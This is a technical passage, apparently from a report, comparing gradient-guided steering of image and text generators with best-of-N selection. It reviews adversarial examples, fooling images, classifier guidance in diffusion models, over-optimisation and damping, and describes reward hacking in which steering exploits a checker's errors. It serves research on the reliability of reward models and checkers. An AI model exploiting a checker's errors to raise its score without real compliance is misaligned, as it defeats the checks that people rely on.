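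Dimension can't be the whole explanation, though. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, whatever the dimension, and illustrates this with images made of two numbers.

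The rise of 10 in the worked example matters only in comparison with the usual difference in score between compliant and non-compliant outputs. If the two kinds differ by 1 in all 10,000 numbers, in the direction of the weights, their scores differ by 100 and a rise of 10 changes few verdicts. If they differ in only 100 of the numbers, their scores differ by 1, and the rise produced by the tiny changes is ten times the real difference. The second premise therefore holds only if the checker puts a lot of its total weight on features that hardly vary among real outputs.

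### Which way the gradient points

In the linear case, the third premise is true by definition. For a neural network, the gradient gives the best direction only near the current input, but following it still finds changes that random noise misses. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits when each image was changed by one step along the gradient. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

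It matters for steering whether the gradient also points towards unnatural outputs. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, tested this by approximating the data manifold, the thin region of image space where natural images lie. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, to find the directions in which a natural image can vary. They then split each adversarial change into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold accounted for only 8% of the effect on the classifier for handwritten digits, 4% for small photographs and 2% for large ones.

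One explanation is that a classifier's training loss is computed only on natural images. The classifier can therefore develop steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold of those images without increasing the loss, and these slopes make the labels easier to fit.

The same experiments also suggest a simpler explanation, that the gradient usually leads off the manifold because nearly all directions do. For the small photographs, the approximate manifold had 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so a random direction would have about 4% of its squared length along it. The adversarial changes were 5.59 times as long as their on-manifold part, compared with 4.89 times for random directions. For large photographs the figures were 5.5 and 6.48, and for digits 3.68 and 7. The gradient therefore has no consistent bias toward leaving the manifold, and any bias toward staying on it is weak.

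### What the score leaves out

CLIP is a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Salvatore and colleagues report that real photographs score about 0.3 for a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and that static scores about 0.25. By following the gradient, they produced images that scored 0.6 and still looked like static. They could do the same for a caption of meaningless letters.

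A score of 0.6 is suspicious because it is twice what a real photograph gets, so an operator who knew the normal range could stop there. The operator can't rely on this warning when a checker outputs a probability of compliance, because good outputs already score close to 1. In either case, finding out whether the image contains a cat requires a person or some other source of information outside the score.

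### Off-manifold outputs and exploited checkers

The second and third premises are about how a search moves, while the fourth is about whether a higher score means anything. Defining "off-manifold" and "adversarial exploitation" exactly keeps these two questions separate.

Let M be the set of outputs that occur naturally. An output is off-manifold if its distance to the nearest point of M exceeds zero, or in practice some tolerance. This definition does not depend on the checker.

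Adversarial exploitation is a change from x to x′ that raises the checker's score, r(x′) > r(x), without raising true compliance, v(x′) ≤ v(x). This definition does not involve M.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes pictures from PicBreeder, a website where people breed computer-generated images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like, and name the objects that emerge. These pictures don't look like photographs, yet a classifier trained on photographs often gave them a label related to the one their breeders had chosen.

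Following a gradient can also find a classifier's errors without leaving the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using artificial data that lay on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a classifier on 50 million points to identify which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then followed the gradient of the classifier's loss, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step. This search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

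Selecting from random draws would almost never find these errors. If the classifier misclassifies fewer than one point in 10 million, the chance that 64 random draws include an error is below 6.4 in a million. The gradient search used at most 1,000 steps.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that even rare errors on these spheres lie near typical points. If the error rate is μ and the dimension is n, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With n = 500, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the bound.

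### Searching on and off the manifold

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) compared the two kinds of search on letters in 1,000 typefaces, randomly rotated, stretched and shifted. Because the researchers controlled how the images were generated, they could compute the natural image nearest to any adversarial one. For unrestricted adversarial examples, the nearest natural image was almost always the original letter, so the search had left the manifold of natural images at nearly a right angle.

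They also searched among natural images only, by changing the rotation, stretch and position instead of the pixels. An error counted only if the original letter remained the most probable one under the true data distribution. These errors were much harder to find, and they became rarer as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, in step with the ordinary error rate. The success rate of unrestricted search hardly changed. A developer who improves a checker by labelling more ordinary outputs may therefore remove few of the errors that gradients find off the manifold.

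Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a harder task, in which a classifier had to detect whether a drawn curve crossed itself. They generated each curve from a list of numbers, so they could compute the correct answer for any curve and create as many training images as they wanted. With 66 million training images, the classifier reached 98.75% accuracy.

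Changing the pixels along the gradient, by amounts that are very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. When only the numbers behind the curve were changed, so that every result was still a natural image, accuracy was 94.8% even at the most damaging size of change. Restricting the search to the manifold of natural images therefore removed more than 90% of its successes. The remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also found hard to judge. For a norm checker, the equivalent errors would be on borderline outputs, which are a milder problem than static that a classifier scores as a cat.

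The results for the curves and the spheres seem to conflict, since the search on the spheres found errors easily without leaving the manifold. This may be partly because the curve restriction excludes far more directions. Keeping a point on its sphere rules out one direction in 500. Each curve image has 3,600 pixels but depends on only 1,200 numbers, so staying on the manifold rules out at least two thirds of the directions. Photographs seem to vary in far fewer directions still, which suggests that restricting a search to natural images would help a lot if the operator knew which images were natural.

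Kindermans and Staats also trained the classifier on images just off the manifold, which they made by adding noise to the training images. The noise had a total length about 32 times that of the pixel changes they were testing. Accuracy after those changes then rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues had used noise no larger than the changes, which may be why theirs failed. The remedy becomes harder as images grow. At twice the resolution, with the same change per pixel, accuracy after the changes was 88.52%. Adding noise had also been much less effective in earlier work on natural photographs.

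### A generator is not an outside attacker

In adversarial-example research, the attacker is usually an outsider trying to defeat the classifier, who needs only one error and can keep looking until one turns up. An operator using steering has no such aim and is concerned with how often ordinary steering ends at an error. The operator can also reduce the guidance strength, stop early or retrain the checker without an adversary's cooperation. But keeping the checker's weights secret, which can hinder an outsider, does not stop the operator's own steering from finding errors, because steering uses those weights.

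Experiments on adversarial examples hold the content fixed, so every changed verdict is an error. Someone steering the rude refund reply wants the content to change, so part of the rise in score may be a real improvement. The experiments show that false gains are plentiful and that following the gradient leads to them, but they don't measure what share of a steered output's gain is false. They could also understate the problem, because most limit the change to something a person would barely notice, while steering often has no such limit.

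### Fooling images without gradients

A checker's errors can also be exploited without gradients. Using only a classifier's scores, Nguyen and colleagues produced "fooling images", which people can't recognise but the classifier labels with near certainty. Their evolutionary algorithm changed images at random, kept any version that raised the score for some class, and repeated the process on those versions. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images for every digit that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

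The task was harder with a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Changing pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The researchers then evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, which narrowed the search. Median confidence reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural images. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with 99.99% confidence.

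This is a good objection to any claim that score-only methods are inherently safe. The guarantee for best-of-N depends on drawing every candidate afresh from the base model. The evolutionary algorithm had no base model, and each generation started from the previous winners, so small departures from natural images could accumulate. The gradient adds a direction of change for every pixel at once. The weak results of pixel-by-pixel evolution suggest that this matters more as outputs get larger, though Nguyen and colleagues did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

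They also tried to repair the classifiers by adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class. For digits, even after 15 rounds of this, evolution kept finding new images that fooled the classifier with 99.99% confidence. For photographs, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect this is because evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

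Averaging the scores of three different networks helped less. Evolved images still reached at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, with a median of 65.2%. Networks seem to share some errors. Two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved to fool one of them, but both were more than 99% confident for only 6.1%.

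### How far the base model's probability restrains the search

The search described so far follows only the checker's score. Steering towards the tilted distribution adds the gradient of the base model's log-probability, which steers the search away from improbable outputs. Without this term, a search over text can drift into garbled strings of words. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 using a model of image probability to discount confident labels on improbable images, but the generative models of the time could not handle large photographs.

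In the linear example, the size of the false gain depends heavily on how well the base model estimates this probability. Suppose each of the 10,000 numbers naturally varies around its current value in a bell curve with standard deviation s, and λ is 10. The most probable output under the tilted distribution then moves each number by λ × weight × s². If the base model estimates s as 1, each number moves by 0.1 and the score rises by 10, the same as without any restraint. If it correctly estimates s as 0.01, each number moves by 0.00001 and the score rises by 0.001. Overestimating the natural variation by a factor of 100 therefore allows a false gain 10,000 times too large.

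Such mistakes are most likely off the manifold, where the base model has seen little or no data. Kindermans and Staats note that earlier defences based on learned manifolds were defeated in practice, which they blame on how hard it is to learn the manifold accurately.

Probability estimates also have trouble with mistakes that look plausible. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) estimated how close an input was to a classifier's training examples of each class. An adversarial change gradually moved the input away from its true class and towards the wrong one. The estimate can easily flag an input that stays far from the wrong class's examples, but it may miss one that ends up very close to them.

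### A checker trained to resist

Another reply is to train a checker whose gradient points towards meaningful changes. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on images of digits altered using the gradient fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

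Such training also changes the gradient itself. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) proves that if a classifier's output changes less when an input moves off the manifold than when it moves along it, the classifier's gradients lie approximately on the manifold. The paper's experiments with several kinds of robust training support this. The third premise then fails in the form the argument needs, because the gradient mostly points towards natural variation. This makes adversarially trained classifiers attractive as guides for image generators. However, Srinivas and Bordt also identify a regime of excessive robustness, so more robustness isn't always better. Stutz and colleagues also needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much training data for an adversarially trained classifier to match the accuracy of an ordinary one.

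Existing robust classifiers are still far from this ideal. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 classifiers of small photographs, including some of the most robust available. Even for the best one, the images it confidently assigned to a class varied in about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. One of the 18 classified 71% of images correctly under the strongest standard tests of small changes. When the researchers started from static and followed this classifier's gradient, they got recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but for most other classes the result still looked like noise.

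## Gradient guidance in diffusion models

A search that follows only a checker's score can drift away from natural outputs. Diffusion models, which power many image generators, limit this drift by estimating at every step which changes would make the image more probable. Researchers have been adding a classifier's gradient to that estimate since at least 2021, and several teams have compared the result with selection on the same generator.

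### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each training image x₀ with random noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the image. The noise level is t, and α_t falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the network dozens or hundreds of times. After each run, the sampler removes some of the predicted noise and, in many versions, adds a little new noise.

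The predicted noise, ε̂, has two uses in steering. Dividing −ε̂ by √(1 − α_t) gives an estimate of ∇log p(x_t), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. The predicted noise also gives a guess at the finished image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

This guess is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. It is blurry early in sampling, when many different images are possible, and sharpens as fewer remain. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) tested such guesses on a simple two-dimensional problem and found them essentially random at the highest noise levels.

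### Classifier guidance

Suppose the operator wants an image with label y, such as "cat" or "complies with the rule". Bayes' rule gives the probability of a noisy image, given that label:

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient with respect to x_t then removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇log p(x_t | y) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t)

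The diffusion model supplies the first term, and backpropagation through a classifier supplies the second. Operators usually multiply the second term by a guidance strength s, which gives

∇log p(x_t) + s · ∇log p(y | x_t).

This is classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol used in 2021 to improve images of a requested class. Its target is the tilted distribution, with log p(y | x₀) as the score and s as λ.

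With a perfect classifier and guidance strength s = 1, the guidance gradient is exactly correct, because p(y | x_t) is the average of p(y | x₀) over the clean images that x_t could become, which is the average the tilted distribution requires. At other strengths, the tilted distribution requires the average of p(y | x₀)^s, but classifier guidance instead raises the average of p(y | x₀) to the power s.

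Averaging label probabilities before raising them to the power s gives a different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose the guidance strength s is 2 and there are two noisy images. The first will certainly become an ambiguous picture that has the label "cat" with probability 0.5. The second is equally likely to become a clear cat or a clear dog. A perfect classifier gives both noisy images a 0.5 for "cat", so guidance weights them equally. The tilted distribution gives the second image twice the weight, because the average of 1² and 0² is 0.5, while 0.5² is 0.25. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that strengths other than 1 do not in general correspond to any valid probability distribution.

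### Checkers that have never seen noise

Classifier guidance needs a classifier that works on noisy images, but most checkers are trained on clean ones. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a small classifier that recognises women in photographs of celebrities, one trained on clean photographs and the other on photographs with the diffusion model's noise added. The clean-trained copy's accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of the 400 noise levels. Its gradients also changed abruptly between neighbouring noise levels, so successive guidance steps pointed in unrelated directions. Guidance with this copy pushed the sampler so far off course that it produced no usable images.

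A common fix is to predict the clean image first and have the checker score that prediction, x̂₀, instead of x_t. In this test, the fix restored most of the lost accuracy and made the gradients much steadier, though still less steady than those of the noise-trained copy. It uses more memory because the gradient must be backpropagated through the diffusion model as well as the checker.

Vaeth and colleagues then smoothed the remaining jumps with a moving average. Each push is 99% the previous push and 1% the new gradient, so directions that persist from step to step build up while those that keep changing cancel. The average starts at zero, so the unreliable gradients at the beginning of sampling have little effect.

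The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images in a separate neural network's representation, and lower scores are better. On a synthetic set of sports balls, guidance towards "baseball" raised the share of images that the classifier called baseballs from 30% to 91%, and the FID against real baseball images fell from 155 to 18.5. On the celebrity photographs, guidance with the smoothed clean-trained classifier even gave a better FID for the target class than guidance with the noise-trained one.

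The FID results are more convincing than the accuracy figures, because the same classifier both steered generation and measured accuracy. On larger face images, it assigned more than 99% of outputs to the target class, although Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered towards features the classifier associates with female faces.

### Checkers trained for better gradients

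Kawar and colleagues tried to improve the gradient itself. The ordinary training loss depends only on a classifier's outputs, and they reproduce a proof that the gradients can change arbitrarily while the loss and accuracy stay the same. They therefore used adversarial training at every noise level, altering each noisy training image along the gradient for up to seven small steps and stopping as soon as the classifier misclassified it. Because these steps follow the gradient, a misleading gradient now affects the loss.

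They tested the robust classifier on a generator that already took the desired class as an input, using 50,000 images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. FID fell from 5.91 without guidance to 2.97 with an ordinary noise-trained classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. The ordinary classifier thus achieved 96% of the robust classifier's improvement. Both classifiers reduced variety. The share of real images that resembled something in the generated set fell from 65% to 59% with the ordinary classifier and 56% with the robust one.

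FID relies on another image classifier, so it isn't a neutral measure here. Kawar and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that guidance might improve such metrics by acting as an adversarial attack on them, so they also showed people 200 pairs of images. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one's, and the rest were "no difference". Adversarial training helped, but by less than we would expect if the worst fears about ordinary gradients were right.

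In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack. Their evidence concerns fine-tuning, in which the reward model's gradient changes the generator's weights. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, a reward model of human preferences. During training they tracked sharpness, meaning how far the score drops under the worst small change to the image. When sharpness was higher, two held-out preference models gave lower scores, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Sharpness and the held-out scores may all drift as training proceeds, so the correlations alone don't show that sharpness lowers the scores.

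Kim and Sim's intervention is better evidence. Before computing each gradient, they moved the image a small step in the direction that lowers its score and made a similar change to the generator's weights. This favours images whose scores stay high after small changes. On one set of prompts, an existing fine-tuning method had raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93, while the score from the held-out model PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the modification, the HPSv2 score was 32.02 and the PickScore score was 21.53. A study with 17 people gave a similar result, though Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive.

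It is unclear how much of this applies to steering, because in fine-tuning, errors in the gradient accumulate in the weights over many updates, whereas steering starts each image from an unchanged generator.

### Over-optimising a correct score

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove that practical guidance over-optimises even a simple score with no mistakes, so correcting the checker's mistakes would not be enough to stop guidance from failing.

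To reach the tilted distribution, the push at each noise level has to be proportional to the gradient of

log E[exp(λ · r(x₀)) | x_t].

This is the logarithm of an average over all the clean images that the noisy image x_t could become. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real image generator. Many methods instead draw a few clean images from x_t, average exp(λ × score) over them, and differentiate the result. Each draw takes extra computation, so the number of draws, k, is often very small.

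As a simple example, a generator outputs single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The operator wants numbers near 1 and uses the score r(x) = −(x − 1)² with λ = 1. The tilted distribution is proportional to exp(−x²/2 − (x − 1)²), which is a bell curve with mean 0.667 and variance 0.333. Its mean lies between 0, where the base model's density is highest, and 1, where the score is highest.

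One-sample guidance gives a mean of 1.076 and a variance of 0.135. On average, the outputs overshoot the target, into the region where the score falls again, and they vary much less than they should. Their average score is higher than the exact tilt's (−0.14 versus −0.44), but so is their KL divergence from the base model (1.15 versus 0.44). One-sample guidance therefore does worse on the combined objective, expected score minus KL/λ, with −1.29 versus −0.88 for the exact tilt.

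The cause is visible in the formula for the push. Suppose that at some point in sampling, the finished number would come from a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Leaving out a factor that both expressions share, the correct push is

2λ(1 − m) / (1 + 2λv)

while the one-sample push averages 2λ(1 − m). One-sample guidance therefore pushes too hard by a factor of 1 + 2λv. At the start of sampling v is 1, so the push is three times too strong. By the end v is 0 and the push is correct.

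The correct push is gentler because an average of exp(λ × score) depends mostly on the best outcomes. The average already includes good outcomes that a noisy state may still reach by chance, so the state needs less of a push. A single sample contains no information about the other possible outcomes. Scoring the predicted clean image has the same problem, because in this example x̂₀ equals m, which gives exactly the average one-sample push.

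Higher strengths mainly destroy variety:

| λ | Exact mean | One-sample mean | Exact variance | One-sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.667 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.076 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 1.205 | 0.111 | 0.0003 |

Lowering the strength alone doesn't solve the problem. At λ = 0.55, one-sample guidance has the variance the operator wanted, 0.333, but its mean is 0.77 instead of 0.667.

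The figures also depend on the sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start. If the sampler adds noise at every step, the same guidance produces a mean of 0.865 and a variance of 0.245. This is still over-optimisation, but the mean no longer overshoots the target.

### More samples, or a weaker push early on

Drawing more samples corrects the push because the estimate gives more weight to high-scoring draws, which shifts the weighted average of the draws towards the target and so weakens the push. But the weighted average can't lie beyond the best draw, and the best of k draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is about 2.0 for 8 draws, and doubling it takes 4,096 draws. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the limit carries over to the final outputs, where the result with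 k samples stays within a constant times √(log k) of the one-sample result.

This matters more when the target is farther away. With the target at 1, the correct push at the start requires a shift of only two thirds of a standard deviation, and eight draws provide most of it. With the target at 10, the required shift is 6.7 standard deviations, which is impossible with fewer than about 4.5 billion draws. In one of Dandapanthula and Boffi's simulations, with λ = 3 and the target 3.5 standard deviations away, increasing k did not help.

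Their remedy, called damping, is to divide by the missing factor. The strength at each step becomes

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t)

where v_t is the variance still to be resolved. In the example, λ_t is one third at the start of sampling, one half midway and 1 at the end. If the base distribution is a bell curve of equal width in every direction and the score is quadratic, damping recovers the exact tilt at no extra cost. Real image distributions are more complicated, so the operator has to treat the width of the bell curve as a setting and tune it.

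Dandapanthula and Boffi tested gradient guidance with and without damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One score was the average amount of blue minus the averages of red and green. Undamped guidance produced flat blue images in which a painter or her candles had disappeared, and it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With damping, the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue. Another score rewarded brightness in one corner, and undamped guidance increased it by removing a welder from the scene. With ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, undamped guidance produced one dramatic scene instead of the requested split scene of a miner above and below ground.

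These pictures are suggestive, but there were only four per setting, and they were compared by eye. The implementation also rescaled each gradient to a fixed length and applied guidance at only 5 of the 28 sampling steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea of pushing less while the outcome is uncertain than for the exact formula. Damping took little compute. A guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with one sample and 37 to 76 with eight.

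### Rules with a yes-or-no answer

Gradient guidance can also have no effect. Suppose a base model produces numbers near −5 half the time and numbers near 5 the other half, and a rule gives 1 to every number from zero upwards and 0 to the rest. With λ = 5, 99.3% of samples from the tilted distribution score 1. With gradient guidance, only half do, the same as with no guidance, because the rule's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that this holds for any finite number of samples, and in their simulation 50.2% of samples scored 1.

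Best-of-n fails only if all n outputs land on the wrong side, so it complies with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 94% with four outputs and 99.6% with eight.

Many rules return only a yes or a no, such as a list of banned words or a safety filter that returns "allow" or "block". An operator can use these verdicts to select outputs, but gradient steering needs a continuous score behind the verdict. The choice of score also affects how strongly an output is pushed towards compliance. Suppose a classifier computes an internal value z and returns the probability of compliance as σ(z). For a badly non-compliant output with z = −10, the slope of σ(z) is about 0.00005, so the output gets almost no push. The slope of log σ(z) at the same point is almost 1. Classifier guidance uses the logarithm, which avoids this problem.

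Even when a score is smooth, its gradient only points towards better outputs nearby. Dandapanthula and Boffi used FLUX to generate images of a diner with a neon sign, and had a small vision-language model judge whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. The score was the model's log-odds of answering "Yes". The average probability of "Yes" was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with undamped guidance and 0.83 with damping. Choosing the best of 16 unguided images gave 0.90.

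Dandapanthula and Boffi call the undamped result reward hacking, but the guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, so it looks more like failed optimisation. Sixteen images also take far longer to generate than one. A guided image takes roughly as long as one and a half unguided ones, so it is fairer to compare a single damped image with the best of two unguided images, which scored 0.86. With only 20 images per setting, the difference between 0.83 and 0.86 is within the margin of error.

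### Steering images without derivatives

Selection can begin before the image is finished. Particle resampling keeps several partly denoised images, scores the predicted clean version of each, copies the high-scoring ones and drops the others. Blockwise search continues one image in N ways for a block of steps, keeps the best continuation and repeats. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tests blockwise search.

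*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that steers images without differentiating the checker. At chosen steps, it predicts the clean version of each of N partly denoised images and finds the one with the highest score. It then pushes every other image towards that one, along the difference between their predicted clean versions. The checker's scores determine only which image the others are pushed towards. The direction of the push comes from the generator's predictions, so thousands of tiny changes chosen to raise the checker's score can't add up.

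Jain and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of gradient guidance with other methods. They steered a generator of small photographs towards each of ten classes, giving every method the same classifier and one million runs of the diffusion model. Their FID scores are on a different scale from the earlier figures.

| Method | Uses the classifier's gradient | FID | Average log-probability from the classifier |
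|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Yes | 0.486 | −0.002 |
| Particle resampling | No | 0.313 | −0.102 |
| Resampling with gradients | Yes | 0.487 | −0.046 |
| Resampling with gradients and tempering | Yes | 0.241 | −0.584 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | No | 0.195 | −0.305 |

Plain gradient guidance made the classifier about 99.8% confident, though it is right only about 85% of the time on real photographs. The guided images were also among the least realistic. Adding gradients to particle resampling raised the classifier's confidence and made the images less realistic. Adding tempering, which phases the score in gradually, more than reversed the loss of realism. Jain and colleagues' own method, which uses no gradients, performed best. It builds a tree of partly denoised images and passes the scores of finished images back to earlier branches, so it relies much less on blurry early predictions.

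Singh and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a learned model of aesthetic quality and compared methods that reached similar scores, which is a fair way to look for damage the score doesn't measure. Compared with the unguided generator, blockwise search raised the aesthetic score by 27%, multiplied FID (lower is better) by 2.6 and reduced the match between image and prompt by 1%. Universal Guidance, a gradient method, raised the score by 30%, multiplied FID by 7.5 and reduced the match by 14%. FreeDoM, also a gradient method, raised the score by 29%, multiplied FID by 4.1 and reduced the match by 5%.

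Gradient methods can also steer images with little loss of quality. When Singh and colleagues steered images towards a reference picture, a simpler gradient method called DPS had the lowest FID of all the guided methods, only 1% above the baseline. It was about six times as fast as blockwise search but steered less effectively. On a measure of similarity to the reference that none of the methods had used for steering, DPS improved on the baseline by 23%, compared with 60% for blockwise search.

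Kim and colleagues steered the same generator with ImageReward and checked the results with two measures not used in the steering. CLIP's score measures how well an image matches its caption, and GenEval tests whether the requested objects, colours and positions are right. Each method produced four images per prompt, and the scores are averages over the four.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIP | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
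|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Best four of five | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.453 | 8.8 |
| Universal Guidance (gradient) | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
| DATE (gradient) | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 | 32.9 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

With Universal Guidance, the score used for steering rises while both held-out measures fall below their unguided values, a typical sign of over-optimisation. DATE also follows gradients and reaches a higher ImageReward score, but both its held-out measures improve slightly. It adjusts the numerical encoding of the text prompt instead of the image, which may make it harder to produce changes that affect only the checker's score.

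Best-of-N Guidance did best on every measure with little extra computation, but its advantage is smaller when the operator needs only one image. When choosing the best of four images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the GenEval score from 0.525 with ordinary best-of-N to 0.555. With the larger generator SDXL and a faster sampler, the score fell slightly, from 0.613 to 0.606.

### Whether gradients themselves are to blame

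Kim and colleagues describe gradient guidance as prone to reward hacking, and the comparisons at similar scores partly support this. But over-optimisation also occurs without gradients. When Jain and colleagues steered with an aesthetic model, particle resampling reached the highest scores at every budget, and its images were visibly over-optimised for every prompt. Singh and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, a score with no usable gradient. Choosing the best candidate after every step raised this score by 83% and reduced the match with the prompt by 12%, compared with 65% and 5% for blockwise search. In a toy problem, the same step-by-step selection collapsed almost to a single point. This is consistent with the bounds on stepwise resampling, which loosen with every round of selection.

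The results also vary widely among gradient methods. Tempering, damping and steering through the prompt's encoding all still use the checker's gradient, but each seems to reduce the harm. So whether a method uses gradients is a poor predictor of how bad the images will be unless one also knows how strongly it steers and when.

Most of these experiments can't show whether bad images result from the gradient exploiting the checker's errors or from guidance so strong that even a perfect checker would lead to them. The bell-curve example proves that the second can happen without the first. Kim and Sim's work is the most direct evidence for the first, since making the score harder to raise through tiny changes improved the held-out scores, but they studied only fine-tuning. Kawar and colleagues tested steering itself, and their small gain from a robust classifier suggests that the classifier's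 adversarial errors were a minor problem in their setting. None of these studies used a checker for harmful content, where a single exploited error can matter more than average image quality.

Access to the gradient does seem to make a difference in one respect. In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) examine a way of estimating the push without differentiating the score. The method weights each sampled outcome by exp(λ × score) and uses the generator's own probabilities to find the direction that would make high-scoring outcomes more likely. They show that this estimate can also be badly biased, even in a simple case where the gradient estimate is exactly right.

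With little computation, the derivative-free estimate leaves the generator almost unsteered, while the gradient estimate can overshoot. With a single sample, the derivative-free push averages zero because there is no other sample to compare it with and its weight cancels out. In the bell-curve example, the gradient-based push from a single sample is up to three times too strong.

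## One text classifier used both ways: Plug and Play Language Models

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered text by using a classifier's gradient to change the numbers from which the model computes its next word, rather than the words themselves. They also used the same classifier to rank finished drafts, and compared plain generation, ranking, gradient steering, and ranking and steering combined on one generator. This is the cleanest early comparison of ranking and gradient steering for text.

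The generator was a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is far weaker than any current chatbot, so its scores are only of historical interest. The results depended on how often the generator already wrote the wanted kind of text, and that dependence may carry over to current models.

### Changing the stored text

When GPT-2 processes a word, each of its layers stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The earlier text affects later words only through these lists, so changing them changes what the model writes next. Before each new word, the procedure has four steps:

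1. Run GPT-2 to get its probabilities for the next word, and have the classifier estimate the probability that the text has the wanted attribute, such as positive sentiment.
2. Backpropagate the logarithm of that probability to the stored keys and values, and change them slightly in the direction that raises it. Repeat this 3 to 10 times.
3. Run GPT-2 again with the changed keys and values to get new probabilities for the next word.
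4. Combine the new probabilities with the original ones and draw a word.

Each small change in the second step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α·g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ΔH is the total change to the keys and values so far, starting from zero, g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length and α is the step size. In the sentiment experiments γ was 1, so every step had the same length in each layer, however large or small the gradient was.

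The sentiment classifier had only about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on film reviews, and its input was the average of GPT-2's internal representations of the text. For topics, they used a list of words instead of a learned classifier. The score was the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to the words on the list, which for science included "atom", "laboratory" and "experiment".

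The classifier has to score the text with the next word included, but backpropagation can't carry gradients through the sampling of a word. Dathathri and colleagues therefore gave the classifier a blend of all the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. No real text contains such a blend, and they acknowledge that using it gives a biased estimate.

### Two light restraints

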